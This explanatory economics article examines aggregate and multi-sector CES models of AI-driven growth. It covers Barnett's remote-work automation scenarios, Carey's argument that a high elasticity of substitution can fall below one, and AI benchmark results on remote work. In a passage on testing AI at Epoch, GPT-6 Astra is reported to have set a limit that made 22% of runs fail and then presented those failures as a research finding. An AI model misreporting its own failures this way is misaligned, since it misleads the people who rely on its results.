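# Aggregate and multi-sector models of AI-driven growth: does a high elasticity of substitution overstate the risk of explosive growth?

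## What does an aggregate production function say about growth from AI?

Economists who study how artificial intelligence (AI) might change economic growth usually start from a production function, a formula for calculating output from quantities of inputs, such as hours of work and machines. An aggregate production function uses a few inputs to calculate the output of a whole economy, measured as gross domestic product (GDP), or gross world product for the whole world. To project the effect of AI, economists count software that can do some kind of work as an addition to the supply of that work, then use the formula to calculate the new level of output.

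Projections of growth from AI range widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years, with others who think world output could plausibly grow by more than 30% a year. The projections depend heavily on how easily work that AI can do can replace work that it cannot. Some of the higher ones measure this with a single number, the elasticity of substitution, and hold it constant while the supply of AI labour grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Critics object that a real economy consists of many industries that buy from one another, and can look flexible today but still run short of something essential once AI labour is abundant.

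### Substitutes, complements and factor shares

A delivery firm uses petrol vans, electric vans and drivers. The two kinds of van are substitutes, so if electric vans become cheaper, the firm buys more of them and fewer petrol vans, and still delivers its parcels. Vans and drivers are complements. If the firm has ten of each, it gains almost nothing from an eleventh van, however cheap, because nobody is free to drive it.

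The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. If electric vans become 1% cheaper relative to petrol vans, and the firm raises its ratio of electric to petrol vans by 4%, σ is 4. The ratio of vans to drivers hardly changes when their relative price does, so σ is close to zero. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one.

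The dividing line is at one because factor shares move in opposite directions on either side of it. A factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to one input. When an input becomes 1% cheaper and σ is above one, buyers increase their use of it relative to other inputs by more than 1%, so its share rises. When σ is below one, they increase it by less than 1%, so its share falls. Where firms compete, the share also measures how strongly an input affects output. If a kind of work earns 34% of all income, 1% more of it raises output by about 0.34%. So when σ is below one, each additional 1% of an input raises output by less as that input becomes plentiful.

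Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, illustrates the two outcomes with examples from economic history. Farming made up most of the output of many pre-industrial societies, but machines made food abundant, and farming is now about 1–2% of US GDP. Powered looms and spinning machines also made cloth far cheaper to produce, but the textile industry's share of the British economy grew. (Some of that growth came from exports rather than demand at home.) Barnett asks which pattern remote work, meaning work a person can do entirely through a computer, would follow if AI took it over.

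### The CES function

He used the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a common choice in macroeconomics:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and R and N are the quantities of remote and non-remote work. A is a multiplier for the general level of technology. The share parameter α (alpha) sets the weight of remote work. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is just under one, the two kinds of work are almost interchangeable. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches one, and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which factor shares never change. When ρ is large and negative, σ is close to zero, as with vans and drivers.

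We measure every quantity relative to its starting level, so R, N, A and Y all begin at 1 and α equals remote work's initial share of income. The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both R and N doubles Y.

The function is named for its constant σ, which is the same at every combination of R and N. An economist can therefore estimate σ from present conditions and apply it to an economy with a thousand times as much remote work. The table shows output as R grows, with N fixed at 1 and α at 0.34.

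| R multiplied by | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 2.19 | 3.01 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 4.79 | 16.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.51 | 10.5 | 130 |

After a doubling of remote work, the highest and lowest figures differ by about 8%, but after a thousandfold increase they differ by a factor of 86. People have observed only small changes in R, and these produce much the same output under each assumption.

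This is because ρ is positive when σ is above one, so R^ρ grows for as long as R does and output has no upper limit. Remote work's share of income also keeps rising (it is 94% at the bottom of the σ = 2 column), and output ends up growing almost in proportion to R. Output has no upper limit at σ = 1 either, but it grows much more slowly.

### Where the ceiling lies

With σ below one, ρ is negative, and R^ρ shrinks towards zero as R grows. The remote term drops out of the formula, and what remains is (1−α)^(1/ρ) times the starting level of output. In terms of the elasticity, the output ceiling is

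(1−α)^(σ/(σ−1)).

If α = 0.34 and σ = 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the ceiling on output is 0.66^(−1), or about 1.5. Unlimited remote work would therefore increase output by only about half. Most of this gain comes early. A tenfold increase in R raises output to 1.44 and lowers the income share of remote work from 34% to about 5%.

Non-remote work is then a bottleneck, an input that stays scarce and limits output however abundant the others become. Several economists call such inputs "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, consider a very simple case where output is a CES combination of many equally weighted tasks, with σ below one. If every task but one is available in infinite quantity, total output equals the quantity of the remaining task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very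 quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

So far N has stayed fixed, which amounts to assuming that the people whose work AI takes over stop working. Suppose instead that all of them move to non-remote tasks. If pay is equal across the two kinds of work, remote workers make up a fraction α of the workforce at the start, and non-remote workers make up 1−α. When everyone does non-remote work, N rises by a factor of 1/(1−α). Constant returns to scale mean that the ceiling rises by the same factor, to

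(1−α)^(1/(σ−1)).

For α = 0.34 and σ = 0.5 this is 0.66^(−2), or about 2.3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones build the same step into a model with many tasks, where labour concentrates on those that machines cannot yet do.

| σ | Ceiling, N fixed | Ceiling, all displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
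| 0.75 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 64 |

The gains can therefore be large even when inputs are complements. With a σ of 0.9, the economy could still become dozens of times larger than today's, and a modest error in σ changes the estimated gains far more when σ is near one than when it is near zero.

The fraction of work that AI cannot do matters at least as much. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive the formula with reallocation for a case where only a tenth of tasks resist automation. With σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. They suggest that ρ would have to be below about −2 (σ below one third) to block massive increases. However, their formula gives a 32-fold rise at ρ = −2 and at least a tenfold rise however low ρ is, because moving all workers onto a tenth of the tasks multiplies the labour there by ten. With two thirds of tasks left, as in the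 example above, the minimum rise is about 1.5-fold.

An actual economy may stay well below these ceilings. Some workers, such as an accountant who can't become a roofer, will be unable to move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. The supply of AI labour is also finite. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI adds only nine times the existing input to any automated task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

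### Explosive growth, and how long it lasts

A ceiling limits the size of the economy, but the dispute about AI is mostly about how fast it might grow. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product of more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold, but also require output to exceed 130% of its previous annual peak, so that a rapid recovery from a disaster does not count. Below, the term means world output growth of 30% a year or more. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20–30 years (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). At 30% a year, it would double every two to three years.

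Growth theory distinguishes a level effect, a one-off rise in output, from a growth effect, a lasting rise in output's growth rate. An economy that rises to a ceiling and stops there has had a level effect, but it grows faster during the rise, and the shorter the rise, the faster the growth. Growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies output by 13.8, so a level effect of that size spread over a decade counts as explosive growth until the decade ends. The tenfold expansion that Epoch AI published as Barnett's favoured scenario falls a little short of that 30% rate, at about 26% a year.

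The hundredfold rise in Erdil and Besiroglu's example would clear the threshold if it took less than about 17.5 years. The 2.3-fold rise would have to happen within about three years. Spread over a decade, it would average less than 9% a year, well short of the threshold but still nearly three times the average growth rate of the world economy since 1900. A low ceiling therefore allows a short burst of explosive growth only if AI spreads through the economy almost at once.

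A growth effect needs an ongoing process, usually reinvestment. Part of output goes into building more AI systems, which produce more output to reinvest. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In their simplest case, machines substitute perfectly for workers, and growth depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year and how much output people save. Output then grows exponentially even if technology stands still. If the machines also improve, the growth rate itself rises. If machines and workers are complements, reinvestment has a weaker effect because each additional machine adds less output than the one before.

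Erdil and Besiroglu estimate roughly how fast the loop could make an economy grow. They assume that AI workers substitute fully for human ones, that technology does not improve, and that an AI system able to do one person's work costs $15,000 to build. They derive that cost from hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Under these assumptions, an economy that saves 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they estimate, which they regard as possible, the economy would have to save all its output to grow that fast. They do not strongly endorse the calculation, and it leaves out the cost of robots.

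Repeated level effects can also add up to lasting growth. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows at a steady rate even though σ stays below one. In their example, the machines' share of income settles at about a third, even as the share of tasks left to people approaches zero. Under the formula for the ceiling with reallocation, if σ = 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year, the pace of modern growth. For the ceiling to rise by 30% a year, machines would have to take over about an eighth of the remaining tasks every year.

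### What several sectors add

An economist who uses an aggregate CES function chooses σ at the outset, and that choice determines whether a ceiling exists. A disaggregated model divides the economy into sectors that have their own inputs and elasticities and may buy from one another. One way to build such a model is with a nested CES, in which the output of one CES function is an input to the next. An input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other, can supply the pattern of purchases.

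In such a model, the economy-wide elasticity between remote and non-remote work is calculated from how easily each industry can swap one kind of work for the other, how easily customers can switch between the industries' products, and how large each industry is. Industry sizes change as remote work becomes cheap, so the local elasticity, measured at the economy's present mix of inputs, may differ from the elasticity at a mix with far more remote work.

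Ben Golub raised a related doubt in his review of Epoch AI's model of AI automation, calling its constant substitution parameter ρ a significant limitation. He expects the relation between people and AI to change as AI improves. Systems that start by doing routine tasks for experienced staff may end up supervising or replacing them. Dividing production into tasks can also make an economy more flexible than a single parameter would suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model the tasks are complements, but firms can switch a task from people to machines when machines become cheap enough, and the elasticity between capital and labour is then no longer equal to σ, the elasticity between tasks.

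Two models can thus agree on today's output, factor shares and elasticity, yet project very different output for an economy with a thousand times as much remote work. The aggregation error is the difference in projected output between an aggregate and a disaggregated model that agree at the starting point. An aggregate model with a σ well above one rules out a ceiling on output by construction, while a disaggregated model with the same local elasticity may have one. The question is whether aggregate models therefore overstate the risk of explosive growth, and by how much.

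## How did an aggregate model project a tenfold economy from automating remote work?

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Barnett asked how much the US economy would grow if AI automated remote work and nothing else. He noted that software was improving quickly at work with language and images, while robots able to clean a whole suburban house still seemed years away, so AI might take over much office work long before it could do physical jobs. To use the CES function, he needed three numbers: remote work's share of the economy (α), the elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work (σ), and the size of the increase in remote work (R).

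### How much work is remote?

Barnett based α on O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label each task by whether a person could do it remotely, and he checked a small random sample of the labels himself. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of the tasks as remote.

The best-known earlier estimate came from the economists Dingel and Neiman, who asked during the COVID-19 pandemic how many jobs people could do at home. They assessed nearly 1,000 occupations in the same database using workers' survey answers. For example, if most people in an occupation worked outdoors every day, or the average respondent used email less than once a month, they treated that as evidence that the work couldn't be done at home. They concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid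 about 46% of all US wages.

Barnett's figure of 34% is a share of tasks, while Dingel and Neiman's 37% is a share of whole jobs. By Barnett's labels, far fewer jobs are fully remote than Dingel and Neiman found. When he grouped the labels by occupation, the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18%.

Barnett attributes the difference to the two studies' purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue through a pandemic, when patients accepted a video call instead of a doctor's visit. Barnett wanted to know which tasks an AI system controlling a computer might soon take over, so he had no reason to relax the usual standard.

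He counted tasks because automation rarely removes an entire occupation at once. If most jobs mix remote and non-remote tasks, many people whose remote work AI takes over could do more non-remote work without changing jobs. A teacher who no longer has to mark essays, for instance, could spend more time in the classroom.

Barnett's α of 0.34 is a share of tasks, but α in the CES function is remote work's share of income. The two are equal only if remote tasks pay an average amount, and Dingel and Neiman's figures suggest that they pay more. If α were 0.46 instead, the output ceiling at σ = 0.5, with non-remote work fixed, would rise from about 1.5 to 1.85 times today's output. Barnett's α is therefore probably somewhat low, though the 46% comes from the broader pandemic definition of remote work.

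### AI as an increase in the workforce

Barnett represented AI as a large number of additional remote workers. He assumed that a digital worker could do whatever a human remote worker does, so automation multiplied R by 100 to 1,000. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he also assumed remote tasks are largely the same as the tasks AI can automate.

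About 160 million people work in the United States. If 34% of their work is remote, that equals the full-time work of about 54 million people. Increasing remote work a hundredfold would then require about 5 billion digital workers, and increasing it a thousandfold would require about 54 billion.

Barnett estimated the computing power needed to run ten billion digital workers continuously. He assumed that each would need 10^14 FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second). The total would be 10^24 FLOP/s, which he equated to roughly 250 million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Each chip would therefore run about 40 workers.

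He called this an enormous amount of computing by today's standards, but thought it achievable in the early 2030s based on projections of chip production. The estimate assumes that every chip runs at maximum efficiency. At a third of that efficiency, the same workforce would need 750 million chips. But a digital worker that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so fewer digital workers could do the same amount of work.

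### The two scenarios

Barnett used the US economy's performance during the pandemic and published estimates for other pairs of inputs to arrive at a range for σ from 0.5 to far above one. He then calculated a pessimistic scenario with σ = 0.5 and an optimistic one with σ = 10. In both, α was 0.34 and about half of the displaced remote workers moved to non-remote work.

He reported that US GDP would roughly double in the pessimistic scenario and grow more than tenfold in the optimistic one. If the expansion took ten years, growth would average about 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% in the second. He considered the optimistic scenario more likely because he thought an elasticity below one contradicted his evidence.

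The optimistic result is easy to reproduce. At σ = 10, ρ is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Suppose first that no displaced workers move, so that N stays at 1, and that technology does not change. A hundredfold increase in R then gives

Y = (0.34 × 100^0.9 + 0.66)^(1/0.9) ≈ (0.34 × 63.1 + 0.66)^1.11 ≈ 31.

For a thousandfold increase,

Y = (0.34 × 1,000^0.9 + 0.66)^(1/0.9) ≈ (0.34 × 501 + 0.66)^1.11 ≈ 303.

The table adds the pessimistic scenario and the effect of moving half of the displaced workers. Like the earlier calculation of the ceiling, it assumes equal pay for the two kinds of work, so moving them increases N by about 26%.

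| R multiplied by | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, half move | σ = 10, nobody moves | σ = 10, half move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.44 | 1.79 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 1.89 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.51 | 1.90 | 303 | 303 |

In the pessimistic scenario, a large part of the gain comes from people changing jobs. Without those changes, output rises by half instead of nearly doubling. At σ = 10, job changes make almost no difference, because AI supplies nearly everything output depends on.

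"More than tenfold" is a cautious description of the optimistic scenario. Under the formula, output reaches ten times its starting level when R has risen only about 30-fold, which would take about 1.6 billion digital workers. If output grew 31-fold over ten years, it would grow by an average of 41% a year; if it grew 303-fold, the average would be 77%. Both rates would count as explosive growth if the rest of the world kept pace with the United States.

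### What σ = 10 implies about prices

The value of additional remote work also differs greatly between the two scenarios. In a CES function, one more unit of remote work is worth α(Y/R)^(1/σ) units of output. At σ = 10, a hundredfold increase in R lowers this value by only about 11%. Firms would employ 5 billion digital workers and still be willing to pay almost as much for another one as they now pay a human remote worker. Remote work's share of income would rise from 34% to 97%.

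At σ = 0.5, with nobody moving, the same hundredfold increase in R reduces the value of an extra digital worker to about 1/4,400 of its starting level, so data-centre owners would probably stop adding digital workers long before R had risen that far. Stopping early would lose little output, since a tenfold increase in R already provides most of the possible gain.

The optimistic scenario also implies a strange physical economy. If nobody moves between remote and non-remote work, output grows 31-fold while the amount of nursing, construction, farming and other non-remote work stays the same. With σ = 10, remote work can replace nearly all the extra non-remote work that would otherwise be needed. This might be plausible for a small shift, such as replacing some business trips with video calls, but a hundredfold increase in remote work requires the same flexibility in parts of the economy where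 nobody has tried it. His critic mainly disputes whether σ could stay so high.

### Barnett's caveats

Barnett acknowledged that the numbers in his formula were uncertain. Economists usually fit a CES function to comparisons between places or to long time series, but he had neither for remote and non-remote work. He fit the formula to pandemic-era data and said the result should be taken with "a huge grain of salt".

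Barnett also considered another explanation for the economy's resilience in the pandemic. Perhaps remote work was not an especially good substitute for in-person work, and many people had been doing work in an office that they could always have done at home. In that case σ could be lower, but α would be higher, since more work could be automated. He argued that automating remote work would have a very large effect either way.

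The formula only partly supports this. With σ at 0.5 and half of the displaced workers moving, remote work would have to make up at least 75% of all work before output could rise tenfold. If it made up half, output could at most triple. That is still a very large gain, but a high α cannot make up for a low σ unless AI can do most of the work in the economy.

Barnett regarded some of his other assumptions as conservative, chiefly constant returns to scale. He argued that the world economy has historically shown increasing returns, because a larger population produces more new technology, and new technology lets everyone use resources more efficiently. Digital workers could have the same effect if they automated AI research or other scientific and technical work. He also left out progress in robotics, which could speed up growth further.

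Better technology would increase A, and the ceiling would rise with it. If AI research increased A fivefold, the pessimistic scenario would produce an economy about 9.5 times as large as today's instead of 1.9 times. The argument therefore matters most in the scenario that Barnett thinks less likely. Its strength depends on how much of research is remote work. A chemist may have to wait for a reaction to finish, and adding more AI researchers would not speed it up.

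Constant returns can also make the projection too high. The formula has only two inputs, both labour, so it doesn't account separately for buildings, machinery, energy or land. For output to grow 31-fold, these would also have to expand, or digital workers would have to find ways to use much less of them per unit of output. Expanding them takes time and, until robots improve, a lot of non-remote work.

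Barnett's personal judgement was that full automation of remote work would highly likely more than double US GDP and would probably increase it tenfold. He did not rule out a hundredfold increase. The formula relates output to inputs and doesn't include time, so the projected growth rates also depend on the assumption that the expansion would take a decade.

### How much remote work can AI do now?

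The Remote Labor Index roughly measures how far AI is from Barnett's premise. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. The index consists of 240 projects, most of them work that people had sold on freelance platforms (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They include product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours.

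An AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of steps on a computer, receives the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which they judge that the AI's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the ranking of 10 November 2026 with 41.3%, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. The best score had therefore doubled about every three months, which cannot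 continue for much longer because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

Better models explain only part of the increase, because the testers also gave the agents more help. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026 the usual limit was $50, and Fable 5 had $150 and up to 24 hours. The testers had also added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work and send it back for revision. For a median project, Fable 5's spending limit was three quarters of the freelancer's fee. Most projects finished below the limit, and prices may fall, but Barnett's billions of digital workers would have to be much cheaper than people.

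Human judges remain necessary because poor work can look convincing. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had to produce a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model it submitted was crude and misshapen. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

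An automation rate of 41% applies only to the kinds of projects in the index, not to remote work as a whole. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance platform. Its designers excluded projects that involve dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to appear. They also excluded some work, including back-end software development, because it was hard to assess on the platform they used for testing. Most remote workers are employees whose duties continue for years and depend on colleagues, so AI's performance on self-contained projects is weak evidence of how well it would replace them.

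In another respect, the index may understate what AI can do. It counts finished projects, while Barnett counted tasks, and an agent can do most of a project's tasks well and still fail the project. Mazeika and colleagues cite separate research in which AI came close to human quality on narrower tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web searches.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found a similar gap when they tested AI on Epoch AI's own work, which included graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements the organisation would apply to an employee's work, but a manager would have rejected or revised the result on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the test runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding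 about the models being tested.

The researchers had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. In a later test of six models, which included Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A larger study suggests that AI will take over remote work gradually. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET, the database that Barnett used. They found that AI mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. This pattern would produce a long period in which AI could do only some remote work, which Barnett's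 calculation leaves out because it compares the economy before and after full automation.

The same formula gives an idea of output in that period. Suppose AI could do 41% of remote work by value, or about 14% of all work, and all other work stayed fixed. At σ = 10, a hundredfold increase in the automated work would raise output about 12-fold, so the economy could grow tenfold before AI could do all remote work. At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited supply of the automated work would raise output by no more than 16%.

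## Why can a high elasticity fall when the economy is split into sectors?

Dan Carey's *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, focuses on Barnett's optimistic scenario, in which σ is 10. Carey argues that even if σ is about 10 today, it could fall below one as remote work increases. The economy could then reach a ceiling, which Barnett's formula rules out.

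Carey also published a technical note and the code for his graphs. Barnett had shared his own code, and he answered Carey's emails. Carey found an error in Barnett's GDP graphs, which Barnett corrected. Barnett also said his article would soon show what happens when displaced workers move to non-remote jobs. Carey planned another post on where bottlenecks might appear.

His argument has three premises:

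1. An estimated elasticity is local, so it may be wrong for an economy with far more remote work.
2. In an economy with several sectors, the aggregate elasticity is a weighted average of the sectors' own elasticities and the elasticity between their products.
3. The weights change as remote work becomes abundant, because spending moves between sectors.

If some of these elasticities are below one and gain enough weight, σ also falls below one. So σ could be 10 today and still fall below one after a thousandfold increase in remote work. Carey wrote that a high σ "can fall arbitrarily quickly".

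### Accountants and bricklayers

Carey's example has two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Each uses both kinds of work. The accountants work mostly at computers, but somebody has to clean their office. The bricklayers work mostly on building sites, but somebody has to send out their invoices. Customers buy a combination of accounting and bricklaying, and this combination is the economy's output. The model is a nested CES:

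Y = [w_1·X_1^ρ_c + w_2·X_2^ρ_c]^(1/ρ_c)

X_i = [a_i·R_i^ρ_i + (1−a_i)·N_i^ρ_i]^(1/ρ_i)

X_1 is the accounting firm's output, and X_2 is the bricklaying firm's output. R_i and N_i are the amounts of remote and non-remote work that firm i uses, and every quantity starts at 1. At the start, w_i is firm i's share of customers' spending, and a_i is remote work's share of firm i's costs.

As before, each ρ corresponds to an elasticity θ (theta), with ρ = 1 − 1/θ. The elasticity θ_c measures how readily customers switch between accounting and bricklaying, and θ_i measures how readily firm i can replace one kind of work with the other. Workers can move between the firms, but remote workers do not take up non-remote work.

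To find σ, suppose remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to non-remote work. The economy then uses σ% more remote work relative to non-remote work and pays 1% less per unit, so remote workers' income rises by about (σ−1)% relative to non-remote workers' income. If remote work's share of all income is a, that share rises by a(1−a)(σ−1) percentage points.

Part of the rise happens inside the firms. By the same reasoning, remote work's share of firm i's costs rises by a_i(1−a_i)(θ_i−1) percentage points. This adds to the economy-wide share in proportion to the firm's share of spending, w_i.

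The rest comes from customers. The price of firm i's product falls by a_i%, because remote work makes up that fraction of its costs, while the average price falls by a%. Customers therefore spend more on products that use a lot of remote work if θ_c is above one, and less if it is below one. Firm i's share of spending changes by (θ_c−1)(a_i−a)%. When we add up the two parts,

a(1−a)(σ−1) = Σ w_i·a_i(1−a_i)(θ_i−1) + (θ_c−1)·Σ w_i(a_i−a)².

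The symbol Σ means a sum over the firms. A standard identity from statistics makes Σ w_i·a_i(1−a_i) and Σ w_i(a_i−a)² add up to exactly a(1−a). The "minus one" terms on the two sides therefore cancel, and dividing by a(1−a) leaves

σ = χθ_c + Σ w_i·[a_i(1−a_i)/(a(1−a))]·θ_i, where χ = Σ w_i(a_i−a)²/(a(1−a)).

The weights add up to one. The weight on customers, χ (chi), depends on how much the firms differ in their mix of remote and non-remote work. If both firms used the same mix, customers switching from one product to the other wouldn't change the demand for remote work, so χ would be zero. If one firm used only remote work and the other only non-remote work, χ would be one and σ would equal θ_c.

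In *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, Baqaee and Farhi (2018) give the same formula for an economy that uses capital and labour. They note that Oberfield and Raval analysed a similar example in 2014, building on Sato's 1975 work on two producers.

### Four economies with a σ of about 10

In all four sets of parameters Carey chose, accounting initially receives 34% of spending, and the two firms have the same elasticity θ_i.

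| Set | Remote share of costs (accounting, bricklaying) | θ_c | θ_i | χ at the start | σ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99, 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 0.956 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.99, 0.01 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.956 | 9.57 |
| 3 | 0.99, 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.956 | 9.56 |
| 4 | 0.75, 0.25 | 44 | 0.01 | 0.230 | 10.14 |

The last two columns come from the formula. In set 2, remote work's share of income is 0.34 × 0.99 + 0.66 × 0.01, or about 0.343, so a(1−a) is 0.2254. For both firms, a_i(1−a_i) is 0.0099. The firms' own elasticities therefore have a combined weight of 0.0099/0.2254, or 4.4%, and customers have the remaining 95.6%:

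σ = 0.956 × 10 + 0.044 × 0.25 ≈ 9.57.

Carey gives 9.56 for this set, a negligible difference, and his other three values match the formula.

In set 1, every elasticity is 10, so the average is 10 whatever the weights. Splitting the economy makes no difference here, and the model behaves exactly like Barnett's. Baqaee and Farhi prove that this holds for any network of producers whose elasticities are all equal.

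The firms in set 2 are 25 times as flexible as those in set 3, yet σ differs by only about 0.01 at the start, too little for any realistic measurement to detect. Today's σ almost entirely reflects how readily customers switch between products, so measuring it would show almost nothing about whether a firm can replace a cleaner with a computer.

Set 4 has a small inconsistency. Carey says remote work starts with 34% of income in every set, to match Barnett, but his figures for set 4 give it 0.34 × 0.75 + 0.66 × 0.25, or 42%. His starting elasticity of 10.14 is correct only for the 42% share. If accounting started with 18% of spending instead of 34%, remote work would earn 34% of income, and a θ_c of about 61 would bring σ back to 10.

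### How σ falls

The next table shows σ as total remote work grows and total non-remote work stays the same. Solving the model at each step gives the same pattern as Carey's graph for sets 2 and 3, in which σ starts near 10 and ends below one.

| R multiplied by | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.57 | 9.56 | 10.14 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0.01 |
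| 100 | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In set 2, a tenfold increase in remote work makes it about 21% cheaper relative to non-remote work. Accounting becomes cheaper too, and because customers readily switch to it, its share of spending rises from 34% to 81%. σ has hardly changed at this point.

After a hundredfold increase, accounting takes 98% of spending, so customers have little bricklaying left to give up. The weight on customers' elasticity has fallen to 53%, and the other 47% is on the firms' own elasticity of 0.25.

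σ falls to one when remote work has increased about 214-fold. By then, bricklaying accounts for less than 0.2% of spending, and its output is about 8% of its starting level. Nearly all the non-remote workers have joined the accounting firm, so few are left for more remote work to draw out of bricklaying. Within accounting, remote work is a poor substitute for the non-remote work that is still needed. As remote work increases further, σ soon settles at 0.25.

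Remote work's share of income rises from 34% to 98% while σ is above one, then falls to about 40% by the time remote work has increased a thousandfold. Its relative price falls by only 41% during the first hundredfold increase, but after a thousandfold increase it is less than 1/700 of its starting level. An economist who observed only the first hundredfold increase would see remote work's income share rising and its price falling modestly, with little sign of a bottleneck.

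In set 4, σ falls below one when remote work has increased only fourfold. (In the repaired version, this takes about a 5.6-fold increase.) The reason is easiest to see if each firm uses the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, which is nearly true when θ_i is 0.01. The economy can then absorb more remote work only by moving people into accounting, and it has to stop when everyone is there. In set 4, accounting's ratio of remote to non-remote work is 75 to 25, while the economy starts at 42 to 58. Remote work can therefore increase by a factor of

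(75/25)/(42/58) ≈ 4.1

before the extra workers have nobody to work with. In set 3, accounting uses 99 parts remote work to one part non-remote work, and the same calculation gives 189. Solving the model exactly, σ falls below one at about 171. If accounting used only slightly more remote work than the economy as a whole, a very small increase would be enough. This is the sense in which σ can fall arbitrarily quickly, although θ_c would have to be enormous for σ to start at 10.

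### What the fall depends on

Carey concludes that a high σ today doesn't guarantee a high σ later, and his examples prove it. They don't establish whether σ would fall in an actual economy, or how soon.

Part of the answer is a theorem about the model. If both firms use some non-remote work and have elasticities below one, σ always ends up below one as remote work becomes almost free, even if θ_c is 44 or 1,000. Remote work's share of each firm's costs then approaches zero, and so does its share of all income, a. The weight χ also approaches zero, because its numerator contains the squares of these small shares, while its denominator is roughly a. As a result, σ approaches the firms' own elasticity, or the higher of the two if they differ.

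The theorem does not establish when σ falls below one, and in these examples the timing depends mostly on how much non-remote work the accountants need. In set 3 they need 1%. If they needed 0.1%, σ would stay above one until remote work had increased about 1,700-fold, beyond the top of the range Barnett considered. If they needed none, σ would never fall, because customers could buy ever more accounting that required no non-remote work. To locate the bottleneck, an economist would have to measure this small fraction very precisely.

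A firm probably needs at least some non-remote work, though. In Baqaee and Farhi's general version of the formula, a firm's cost shares include the work it uses indirectly, through its suppliers. An accounting firm whose staff all work on computers still buys electricity and hardware, and people have to build and repair the power lines. Even a company staffed entirely by AI would depend on some non-remote work until robots could do it.

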